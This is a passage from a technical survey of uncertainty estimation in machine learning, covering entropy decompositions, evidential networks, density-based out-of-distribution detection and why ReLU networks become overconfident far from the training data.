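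Suppose we pick a model at random and draw an answer from its probabilities. The mutual information is the average amount by which learning which model we picked reduces our uncertainty about the answer. If there are two possible answers, and two models give one of them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, learning which model we picked reduces the uncertainty from 0.693 to 0.056 nats.

The formula also distinguishes the two coins. Both start with a total entropy of 0.693 nats, all of which is average entropy for the fair coin. For the coin of unknown bias, 0.500 is average entropy and 0.193 is mutual information, which falls to 0.084 after three heads in a row.

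### Splitting the variance

In regression, each network m outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². If μ̄ is the average of the means, the variance of the combined prediction is

(1/M) Σₘ σₘ² + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The average of the networks' variances represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their means represents epistemic uncertainty. Suppose four networks forecast temperatures of 18, 20, 20 and 22 degrees, each with a variance of 1. The combined forecast is 20 degrees with a variance of 3, of which 1 is aleatoric and 2 is epistemic. If all four had forecast 20 degrees with a variance of 3, the total variance would be the same, but the epistemic part would be zero.

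Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the mixture of bell curves with a single bell curve that has the same mean and variance. This makes intervals easier to compute, but it hides some disagreements. If two networks predict 0 degrees and two predict 20, each with a small variance, the single bell curve peaks at 10 degrees, a temperature to which every network assigns a very low probability.

Training can also move uncertainty from one part to the other. The slope of the regression log loss with respect to the mean is (μ − y)/σ², so a large predicted variance shrinks the gradient that corrects the mean. Gillis and Trappenberg note that training therefore neglects regions where the network fits badly. The fit there can stay poor, with the errors counted as noise.

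### Evidential networks

An evidential network is designed to express both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass. It outputs a distribution over lists of class probabilities, usually a Dirichlet distribution, instead of a single list. For each class k, the network produces a non-negative number eₖ, the evidence, and sets the Dirichlet parameter αₖ = eₖ + 1. If S is the sum of the αₖ over all K classes, the predicted probability of class k is αₖ/S. The ratio K/S, known as vacuity, measures the lack of evidence.

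With two classes and no evidence, the predicted probabilities are 0.5 each and the vacuity is 1. With 98 units of evidence for each class, the probabilities are still 0.5 but the vacuity is 0.01. An evidential network can therefore represent the difference between the two coins. Training it to do so is harder, because the training data contain only labels and no correct values for the vacuity.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, proved that common training losses do not reward a faithful report of epistemic uncertainty. These losses charge the expected Brier score or log loss of a list drawn at random from the network's output distribution. For a coin with an unknown chance of heads θ, the expected Brier score is

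2(y − θ̄)² + 2 Var(θ)

where y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and θ̄ is the mean of θ. The variance adds to the loss whatever the outcome, so the network can always lower its loss by pretending to know θ. After one toss that lands heads, a flat distribution over θ has a loss of 0.667, while complete certainty that the coin is fair has a loss of 0.5. Bengs and colleagues showed that the same holds for every convex loss, including the log loss. The output with the lowest loss puts all its weight on a single value of θ, however few tosses there have been.

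Developers counteract this with a penalty for departing from the flat distribution. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), which introduced a widely used version of the method, phases the penalty in over the first ten rounds of training. Bengs and colleagues proved that too small a penalty leaves the false certainty in place, while too large a penalty keeps the output spread out even with unlimited data. Their proofs don't rule out a suitable weight in between, but in their simulations of a fair coin, the reported uncertainty depended strongly on the weight chosen. They measured the spread of the output on a scale from 0, for a single value, to 9.97, for a flat distribution. With a penalty weight of 0.00001, the spread was 0 after only ten tosses. With a weight of 0.1, it was 6.53 after 100 tosses. With a weight of 10, it took 10,000 tosses to fall to 6.53.

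*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) defends high uncertainty away from the training data as an intended result of the flat prior and the penalty. But the uncertainty then depends more on the designer's settings than on what the data have established, which is what critics object to. Evidential networks have also done poorly in practice. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared uncertainty methods on ImageNet and found two evidential methods worse than an ordinary single network at identifying likely errors.

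### What mutual information measures

Methods that compare several models avoid this training problem, but they still need a number that summarises the disagreement. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept that the entropy formula is mathematically correct but question whether its parts should be called aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

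Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias should have the highest possible epistemic uncertainty. Yet a flat distribution over the bias gives a mutual information of only 0.193 nats, out of a possible 0.693. The maximum occurs when the coin is certain to be either one that always lands heads or one that always lands tails, and both are equally likely. Someone in that position knows a great deal about the coin and needs only one toss to learn the rest. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

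They also object that the measure depends on where the predicted probabilities fall, as well as how far apart they are. Two models that give 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.020, while two that give 0.75 and 0.95, which are equally far apart, have 0.042. Whether this is a fault depends on how the measure is used. A change from 0.75 to 0.95 cuts the probability of the other class from 0.25 to 0.05, and someone insuring against that outcome would care about this fivefold ratio.

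Mutual information always rises when the hypotheses spread further apart around the same average, because entropy is concave and the wider spread lowers the average entropy. The paper also objects that mutual information can fail to rise in this case, which is wrong. Its example doesn't support the objection because the two distributions it compares have different averages, 0.7 and 0.5.

The objection to the aleatoric part is stronger. The average entropy is an estimate of the noise that depends on how much the observer knows. For the coin of unknown bias, it falls from 0.500 to 0.417 nats after three heads, although the coin has not changed. If the coin is in fact fair, the true value is 0.693 nats throughout, so the three tosses have made the estimate worse.

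This also casts doubt on treating total uncertainty as the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Before any data arrive, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they share a scale, subtracting one from the other gives zero aleatoric uncertainty, even when the outcome is random. Wimmer and colleagues suggest that the difference is at best a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty.

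Their experiments with sets of ten networks show similar problems. On CIFAR-10, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty fell as the training set grew, although the images in smaller sets were no noisier. When the researchers shrank the images to about 3 by 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed, but a deep ensemble's epistemic uncertainty stayed low and almost constant. The split between the two kinds of uncertainty also depended on the method as well as the images. In a test with networks trained to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, the researchers showed them nearly square shapes. Much of a deep ensemble's estimated uncertainty was aleatoric, whereas most of a Laplace approximation's was epistemic.

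### Comparing models in pairs

Mutual information compares each model with the average of all models. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, argue that this treats the average as if it were the truth. When two models give 0.99 and two give 0.01, the average is 0.5, which none of the models supports. They propose comparing every model with every other model instead:

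(1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ KL(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ)

This expected pairwise divergence equals the mutual information plus the average divergence of p̄ from each model, so it is never smaller than the mutual information. For the four models at 0.99 and 0.01, it is 2.25 nats, of which 0.64 is mutual information.

The pairwise measure has no upper limit, so one model that gives a class almost no probability can dominate the result. If the four probabilities move to 0.999999 and 0.000001, the pairwise measure rises to 6.9, while the mutual information only rises from 0.637 to 0.693. Gillis and Trappenberg discuss a bounded alternative, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model in a pair with the average of the two. It is more stable but responds less to strong disagreement.

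Pairwise comparison also fails to address the complaint that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. The pairwise measure is 0.5 nats for the coin of unknown bias but infinite for a coin that either always lands heads or always lands tails.

The practical gains have been uneven. Schweighofer and colleagues used both epistemic measures to separate ordinary ImageNet pictures from unfamiliar ones. With Monte Carlo dropout, the pairwise measure raised the AUROC from 0.682 to 0.720. With an ensemble of different pretrained networks, it made almost no difference (0.718 against 0.717).

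Other measures keep the comparison with the average but replace the logarithm. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) builds measures of both kinds of uncertainty from any proper scoring rule. With the Brier score and two classes, the epistemic part is twice the variance of the models' probabilities. It is 0.02 whether two models give probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 or 0.75 and 0.95, so it no longer depends on where the probabilities lie, only on how far apart they are. It is still largest when the models are certain of opposite answers.

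*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the dispute to an unstated choice that every measure of uncertainty involves: which model makes the prediction, and what stands in for the unknown truth. The prediction can come from one fixed network, the average of the networks' predictions, or a network drawn at random. The same three options can stand in for the truth, which gives nine measures. Only measures that compare with the average are certain to stay finite.

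In tests with ensembles of ten networks, comparing a single network with each of the others gave the best measure of uncertainty for that network's predictions, while a measure of total uncertainty worked best for the averaged prediction. The differences were small. When the researchers discarded up to half of the predictions, starting with the most uncertain, average accuracy on the rest differed by less than 0.3 percentage points between the leading measure and mutual information.

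### When every model is wrong in the same way

These measures detect only disagreement among the models under consideration. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the answer is always the square of the input. A developer fits straight lines to a very large sample. Every fit gives nearly the same flat line at one third, and the errors have a variance of 0.089. Because the lines barely differ, the epistemic uncertainty is close to zero and the errors count as noise, although the data contain no noise. A developer who fits parabolas instead finds no uncertainty of either kind.

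In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) separate several sources of epistemic uncertainty. Results can vary with the randomness of training and with the particular sample of data. The class of models may be too narrow to contain the truth, or the model may be used outside the conditions it was trained in. A deep ensemble varies only the starting weights and the order of the examples. Its members may disagree where the data are thin, but their disagreement does not reflect uncertainty about assumptions they all share.

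The boundary between noise and ignorance therefore depends partly on the choice of models. Haußmann and colleagues give the example of a die, whose roll is random in a model that ignores its exact motion and predictable in one that tracks it. They see an exception in quantum mechanics, where no richer model would predict when a radioactive atom will decay. Most noise in machine learning is more like the die roll. Bengs and colleagues point out that a richer class of models can also increase epistemic uncertainty, because more functions then fit the same data.

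Researchers disagree about how to use the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, concludes that no exact split is possible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two-way division is too simple and starts instead from a decision and the consequences of getting it wrong. The reducible part of the uncertainty is then how much new data is expected to lower it. For a doctor with an unclear scan, this means how much a second scan or a blood test is expected to help, which can differ between the two tests even though the network's prediction is the same.

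## What "far from the training data" means, and why uncertainty should rise there

The expectation that uncertainty should rise away from the training data rests on a short argument:

1. No training data lie near the input.
2. Many functions fit the training data but give different answers at that input.
3. A good measure of uncertainty reflects how much those answers differ.
4. The uncertainty at that input should therefore be high.

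Deep ensembles and the Laplace approximation use this kind of disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) also treats conflicting answers from perturbed versions of a network as a sign that its prediction is unreliable.

### Functions that fit the data

How much the fitting functions differ depends on which functions are possible in the first place. A Gaussian process makes this easy to calculate. It is a probability distribution over functions, under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint bell curve. A similarity function called the kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. After one noise-free observation at x₁, the variance of the function's value at x is

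k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / k(x₁, x₁)

The first term is the variance before any data, and the second is how much the observation reduces it. The formula includes the observation's location but not its value.

A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2), which makes function values similar at nearby inputs and almost unrelated at distant ones. With one observation at 0, the variance at x is 1 − exp(−x²). The linear kernel, xx′, allows only straight lines through the origin. With one observation at 1, the variance at x is x² − x² = 0 for every x.

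| Input x | Variance, squared-exponential kernel, observation at 0 | Variance, linear kernel, observation at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0 |

With the squared-exponential kernel, the variance rises with distance, as the argument implies, and levels off at 1, its value before the observation. The argument's second step fails for the linear kernel. Only one straight line passes through both the origin and the observed point, so the data determine the function's value at every input, however far away.

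Even with the squared-exponential kernel, what counts as "far" depends on a setting called the length scale, which was 1 in the table. With a length scale of 10, the variance at 2 is 0.04 instead of 0.98.

If the observation at 1 in the linear case has a noise variance of 0.01, the slope is no longer certain, and the variance at x becomes about 0.0099x². It reaches 0.99 at 10 and 99 at 100. But the variance is still zero at the origin, so it is lower there, where there are no data, than at the observed point.

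With a kernel for functions that repeat with a period of 1, one noise-free observation at 0 reduces the variance to zero at every whole number. Similarly, someone who knew that Valdenegro-Toro's sine curve repeats could predict it confidently far outside the training range.

The expectation that uncertainty should rise far from the training data therefore depends on an assumption about functions, roughly that their values near the data reveal little about their values far away. In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) qualify this expectation with the condition "in the absence of strong prior knowledge". They add that if the true logits are known to be linear in the input, confident extrapolation may be justified in certain directions.

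However, this knowledge has to be correct, because the variance does not reveal a wrong assumption, as with the straight lines fitted to a parabola earlier. If the true function is x², the linear kernel predicts 10 at x = 10 with no uncertainty, but the correct answer is 100.

### From different answers to an uncertain prediction

Functions can also differ without making the prediction uncertain. Suppose three binary classifiers favour the same class, with logit differences of 5, 20 and 50. Their probabilities for that class are 0.993 and two values almost equal to 1, so the mutual information is about 0.002 nats. A measure based on the logits would show strong disagreement even though the probabilities barely differ.

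In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) give a different argument for uncertainty that does not compare functions. They consider a chatbot trained only on questions about the weather that may receive questions on any subject. Its training data contain no information about the correct answers to questions about other subjects, so they look for the prediction that does best in the worst case.

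With two classes, a forecast of 0.9 for one class has a Brier score of 1.62 if the other turns out to be correct. An even split scores 0.5 whatever happens, and every other forecast has a worse worst case. The best prediction for an input x is then a mixture:

p(y | x) = q · p_in(y | x) + (1 − q) · uniform

Here q is the probability that x belongs to the training domain, and p_in is the prediction the model has learned there. With two classes, if the model would give a class a probability of 0.9 and q is 0.5, the mixture gives it 0.7. Liu and colleagues prove that this mixture is optimal for a family of scoring rules that includes the Brier score and the log loss.

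The proof allows the true relation outside the domain to be anything, including the one most harmful to the forecaster. This is an extreme form of the assumption behind the squared-exponential kernel. Someone who knows that the relation is linear, or that it repeats, can rule out most of these relations and has no reason to prefer an even split.

### Distance between inputs

The argument also requires a definition of "near". The simplest is the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers, such as the pixel values of two pictures. In a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moving the stripes sideways by one pixel swaps black and white everywhere, so the moved picture is as far from the original as possible. A plain mid-grey picture is only half as far away, although it has no stripes.

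Another definition uses the convex hull of the training set, which contains every weighted average of the training examples. Many researchers call prediction inside the hull interpolation and prediction outside it extrapolation, and expect extrapolation to be harder. But *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that with more than about 100 dimensions, almost every new input lies outside the hull, even if it comes from the same source as the training data.

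An input is outside the convex hull of the training data if it is more extreme than every training example in even one direction, and high-dimensional spaces have a vast number of directions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) makes the related point that the volume of a high-dimensional object lies mostly near its boundary. In a ball with 100 dimensions, the outermost 1 per cent of the radius holds 63 per cent of the volume. With 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, it holds practically all of the volume.

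Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly at random from a ball. As the number of dimensions d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of the training set unless the set has more than about 2^(d/2)/d examples. For 100 dimensions, the formula gives about 11 trillion examples.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested real pictures, which do not fill a ball evenly. They passed ImageNet pictures through a pretrained network and kept a random selection of the 512 features it computed. With 10 features, 90 per cent of the test pictures lay inside the hull of about a million training pictures. With 20 features the share was 26 per cent, and with 30 it was 1 per cent. The share can shrink like this even if the data lie on a thin curve, because the hull has as many dimensions as the curve winds through.

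Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the choice of space matters. When he used a second network to compress the activity of a network's last hidden layer into a few dimensions, most test examples lay inside the hull. *Over-parameterization* (2022) found that test images lay outside the hull even in a 64-dimensional feature space, but only by a limited distance.

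Bonnasse-Gahot nevertheless agrees with Balestriero and colleagues that whether a point lies inside the hull is a poor guide to performance. Networks classify most ordinary test pictures correctly, although nearly all of these pictures lie outside the hull in pixel space. An uncertainty measure that rose sharply outside the hull would therefore flag almost all of them. The hull also includes gaps in the training data, such as the empty centre when the data form a ring.

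### Why density misleads

Probability density seems to avoid these problems, because it should be high where training examples are common and low in gaps and beyond the edges. A normalizing flow is a network that calculates a density for any input. It uses a reversible function to convert an input x into a list of numbers z of the same length, and training makes z follow a standard bell curve. The density of x is the density of z multiplied by a factor for how much the function stretches or compresses space near x.

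Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They reported densities in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of values in the picture, so fewer bits mean a higher density.

| Training data | Test pictures | Bits per dimension |
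|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | Single-colour pictures | 0.589 |
| Clothing | Clothing | 2.958 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.833 |

The unfamiliar house numbers had higher densities than the CIFAR-10 test pictures. The gap is about 1.075 bits in each of 3,072 dimensions, so a typical house number had a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test picture. Two other kinds of generative model also gave the house numbers higher densities, and averaging five flows made almost no difference. A flow trained on house numbers, however, did not give CIFAR-10 pictures higher densities.

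Nalisnick and colleagues explain that pixel values in SVHN, the collection of house numbers, have similar averages to those in CIFAR-10 but vary less, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Reducing the contrast of pictures from either collection raised the density the model assigned to them.

A standard bell curve in 3,072 dimensions shows the same effect. It is densest at its centre, but nearly all random draws from it lie about 55 units away (the square root of 3,072), because the region around the centre has so little volume. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed flagging inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. This method detected several of the difficult collections, but results for the same pair of collections varied drastically between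 types of model.

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) traced the problem to the simplicity of the pictures. Averaging the pixels in pictures of random noise over larger and larger blocks raised the density at each step. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between log density and compressed file size was below −0.9. Correcting for file size raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. For CIFAR-100, whose pictures resemble those in CIFAR-10, it rose only from 0.582 to 0.736. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) makes a similar correction by comparing the density with that from a second model, which represents only the background.

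One explanation is that the models are wrong. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives the example of a single bell curve that peaks at about zero when fitted to data in which zero is highly unusual. The models must be making some error of this kind on house numbers, because a perfect model of a source that never produces house numbers would give them a density of zero.

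*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) shows how a well-trained model can make such an error. Simple pictures vary in fewer ways than complex ones, so they occupy a thinner region of the space. In one version of the paper's example, a model draws only one sample in a thousand from a thin region, yet the density there is ten times higher than in the main region. Training barely penalises the mistake, because the thin region holds so little of the total probability.

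A better fit would not solve the problem in general. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use an identity for the average log density of training data from a source P minus that of data from another source Q, under a model p:

E_P[ln p] − E_Q[ln p] = KL(Q ‖ p) − KL(P ‖ p) + H(Q) − H(P)

With a perfect model, KL(P ‖ p) is zero, but the result can still be negative if Q has much less entropy than P. If P is a standard bell curve and Q has the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.1, KL(Q ‖ p) is 1.81 and the difference in entropy, H(Q) − H(P), is −2.30. Data from Q then have a higher average log density than data from P, by about 0.5 nats in each dimension.

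Kim and Yoon also added slight random noise to the house-number images, which raised their entropy. The AUROC rose from a very low value to nearly 1, although the images still showed house numbers. The density had tracked how random the pixels were rather than what the images showed.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object that density depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose a factory makes square tiles with sides spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre, so that all side lengths have the same density. If the factory records areas instead, a tile with a side of 0.1 metres has nine times the density of one with a side of 0.9 metres, although the tiles are the same. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable reversible change of coordinates can produce any ranking of the inputs by density. It can also make the density constant, in which case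 the typicality test accepts everything. They conclude that detecting anomalies by density requires explicit assumptions about what makes an input unusual.

Density can still be useful in practice, especially for data with fewer dimensions than images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a flow on 47 tabular datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.858, higher than any of the 13 other methods achieved. They attribute this to the smaller number of features and the weaker correlations between them. However, they count a reversal only when most other methods do clearly better. On a yeast dataset, the flow's AUROC was below 0.5, but they did not count it because most other methods also scored below 0.5.

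### Learned features and new meanings

Distances between a classifier's learned features ignore many irrelevant differences between pixels, but they can also ignore relevant ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. They tried to detect the dogs using the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how widely the training features spread in each direction, but the AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. The training task did not require features that separate dogs from cats, so the two overlapped. A Gaussian process given only these features would be about as certain about the dogs as about the cats.

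In larger networks trained on ImageNet, useful differences were often present but mixed with irrelevant ones. Keeping only the most informative directions raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But Li and colleagues needed examples of the unfamiliar pictures to find those directions, and the directions that worked best for one collection made detection worse on others.

The dogs are new in meaning to this classifier because dog is not one of its classes, but they would not be new to a classifier that sorts pictures into animals and vehicles. Novelty in this sense depends on the task, so a distance calculated from the inputs alone cannot capture it. It also limits the original argument, because every function that fits the training data must label a dog as an airplane, a cat or a truck, and all of them may give the label cat. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish uncertainty about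 which label is correct from uncertainty about whether the input comes from the training source at all.

### Two formal criteria

Liu and colleagues define a model as distance aware if some summary of its predictive distribution, such as the entropy or variance, can be written as

u(x) = v(d(x)), where d(x) = E‖x − x′‖²

Here v is a monotonic function, which should increase when it represents uncertainty, and d(x) is the average squared distance from x to the training data x′. The distance has to be meaningful for the data, such as the difference in meaning between sentences, and Liu and colleagues warn against using raw pixels. Their example of a distance-aware model is a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, which is also the basis of SNGP, the network they built to meet the definition.

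But the formula, taken literally, does not fit their example. The average squared distance to a set of points equals the squared distance to their mean plus a constant, so it measures how far an input is from the centre of the data. The table shows this for two noise-free observations, at −3 and 3.

| Input | Average squared distance | Distance to nearest observation | Gaussian process variance |
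|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 109 | 7 | 1.00 |

The average squared distance to the data is smaller at 0, in the empty gap, than at the observations themselves. The variance of the Gaussian process is high in the gap and zero at the observations, so it cannot be a monotonic function of that average. The distance to the nearest observation gives a more sensible order.

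Park and Blei (2024), in *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*, propose density as the standard instead. Their criterion requires that

Var[f(x)] ∝ E(x)

where the energy E(x) is minus the logarithm of the input's estimated density, up to a constant. Inputs that are improbable under the training data should therefore have a higher variance. Park and Blei wanted to correct methods that report too little uncertainty in gaps between training examples, and they designed network layers that satisfy the criterion.

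The criterion comes from Bayesian linear regression, which meets it exactly when the density is a bell curve centred on zero. The noisy straight line through the origin is one example. Its variance, 0.0099x², is proportional to the energy, but is lowest at 0 even though the only observation is at 1. If the noise shrinks towards zero, so does the variance at every input, while the ratios between the variances at different inputs stay the same. The criterion therefore fixes the relative uncertainty at different inputs, but not its absolute level.

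The result also depends on the density model. If the density came from the flow trained on CIFAR-10, the criterion would require less uncertainty for images of house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images.

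## What ordinary networks do far from the training data

Away from the training examples, a network's outputs follow from its architecture and from side effects of training. Hein and colleagues proved that the confidence of a ReLU classifier tends to one along almost every ray from the origin. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions usually drift towards a cautious constant as images and texts become less like the training data. The results are compatible because they concern different ways of moving an input away from the data.

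### A proof that confidence tends to one

Take an input x and multiply every number in it by a growing factor α. The input then moves outwards along a ray from the origin. According to the theorem, for almost every x there is a class k whose probability satisfies

pₖ(αx) → 1 as α → ∞

The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks whose units are ReLUs or close variants. The proof has four steps:

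1. The finitely many regions of a ReLU network, inside which every logit is linear, are convex. This means that the straight line between any two points of a region stays inside it.
2. A ray that leaves a convex region can never come back to it. Since the number of regions is finite, the ray crosses finitely many borders and then stays in one region for ever.
3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ holds the slopes of the logit and aₖ is its constant. Let k be the class with the largest vₖ·x. Its lead over any other class l is α(vₖ − vₗ)·x + aₖ − aₗ, which grows linearly with α.
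4. The probability of class k is 1 / (1 + Σₗ exp(−leadₗ)), where the sum runs over the other classes. As every lead grows, every exponential shrinks to zero and the probability tends to one.

"Almost every" excludes the directions in which two classes tie for the fastest-growing logit. The theorem also assumes that no two logits have identical slopes within a region. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak, but a network whose only hidden unit computes max(x, 0) violates it. Every logit is constant for negative x, so the confidence there doesn't change.

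Suppose a two-class classifier takes a single input x, and the gap between its logits is 0.5x. The table gives its confidence at three temperatures.

| Input x | Logit gap | Confidence, T = 1 | Confidence, T = 2 | Confidence, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.993 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 100 | above 0.99999 | above 0.99999 | 0.99995 |

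Temperature scaling divides every gap by the same number, so confidence still rises, but at larger inputs. At a temperature of 2, the network needs an input of 20 instead of 10 to reach a confidence of 0.993. A temperature high enough to keep confidence low at 200 would leave it near chance at 1 or 10, where the training data might lie. With two classes, changing the temperature doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence. An input of 200 still has higher confidence than any ordinary input, so a detector that flags low confidence will flag every ordinary input first.

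The softmax alone does not cause this behaviour. Hein and colleagues proved the opposite for radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, the bumps approach zero, so the softmax gives nearly equal probabilities.

### Inputs with and without a limit

The theorem applies only to inputs that can be scaled up without limit. Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so an image whose largest value is 0.8 can be scaled up by a factor of at most 1.25 and remain valid. The theorem therefore implies nothing directly about an image classifier's confidence on real images.

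Classifiers can still be highly confident on meaningless images whose pixel values stay within the valid range. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise until an ordinarily trained classifier reached 99.9 per cent confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. After they moved the multiplied images back into the valid range, each of the four classifiers still had a confidence above 95 per cent on at least 98.7 per cent of them. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and cutting it off at 1 sets about 88 per cent of the values to the maximum, so the noise images for CIFAR-10 were mostly white with scattered darker values. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, found meaningless, almost blank images that ImageNet classifiers, including a vision transformer, label with near certainty.

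Some inputs, such as incomes, distances and dates, have no natural limit. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) predict which of three clinical stages a person will be in, using a brain scan, the person's earlier records and the time being predicted. They prove that ordinary ReLU classifiers become overconfident in predictions far in the future. The argument about rays explains why, since a ray can start at one person's data and change only the time. If the logits grow at different rates along that ray, the stage with the fastest-growing logit eventually receives almost all the probability, whatever course the disease takes.

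Hoffmann and Klein trained on data from 2005 to 2008 and tested on people from the same study who returned between 2016 and 2025. Their own model, which has a Bayesian last layer, did better on these long-term predictions, but the real-world evidence is limited because only 103 later observations were available.

### Straight lines in regression

The output of a regression network does not pass through a softmax, so it can grow without limit in the outermost region, where the network is linear. The argument from finitely many regions shows only that the output eventually becomes linear, which could happen very far from the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that it usually becomes linear almost as soon as inputs leave the training range. They trained ReLU networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside that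 range, along directions from the origin. The lines always explained more than 99 per cent of the variation.

Xu and colleagues also proved a version of this for two-layer networks. The difference between the prediction's slope and its final value shrinks roughly as 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained with infinitely small steps, but networks of various depths and widths behaved the same way in their experiments.

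Suppose a network has learned the function x² from inputs between −3 and 3. The slope of x² at 3 is 6, so a network that fits the curve well will continue past 3 roughly along the line 6x − 9.

| Input x | True value x² | Line 6x − 9 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| 6 | 36 | 27 | 9 |
| 200 | 40,000 | 1,191 | 38,809 |

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on this task with different kinds of unit. One network used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers. It predicted about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, close to the straight line. A single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens in the other, but a network that fits x² normally contains units facing both ways, and 14 of the 15 networks they trained grew on both sides. A network of sigmoid units, which level off in both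 directions, flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

Extending a straight line is sometimes correct. Xu and colleagues proved that if the true function is linear and the training data surround the origin in every direction, their idealised network converges to the true function everywhere as the data grow. The condition on directions fails if one feature never varies or if some features always have the same sign, and in their experiments errors were much larger in these cases. Rocha and colleagues add the example of |x|, which is linear on each side of zero. A ReLU network trained on an interval around zero continues it almost without error outside that interval.

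The uncertainty estimate extrapolates in the same way as the prediction. Many regression networks output the logarithm of the variance, which keeps the variance positive. In the outermost region of a ReLU network, this logarithm is also a linear function of the input, and its slope reflects how the noise was changing near the edge of the data. Suppose the noise shrinks towards the right-hand edge, so that the logarithm falls by 0.5 for each unit of x. If that trend continues, the predicted variance ten units further out is smaller by a factor of about 150, even if the error in the mean has grown enormously. If the noise had been increasing instead, the predicted uncertainty would be high there, but because of the trend in the noise rather than the lack of data.

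### Drift towards a constant

Kang and colleagues studied high-dimensional inputs, mainly images. They compared each prediction with the best constant, the single output that would minimize average training loss if the network ignored its input. For classification with log loss, the best constant is the class frequencies in the training data. For a regression network that outputs a mean and a variance, it is the mean and variance of the training targets.

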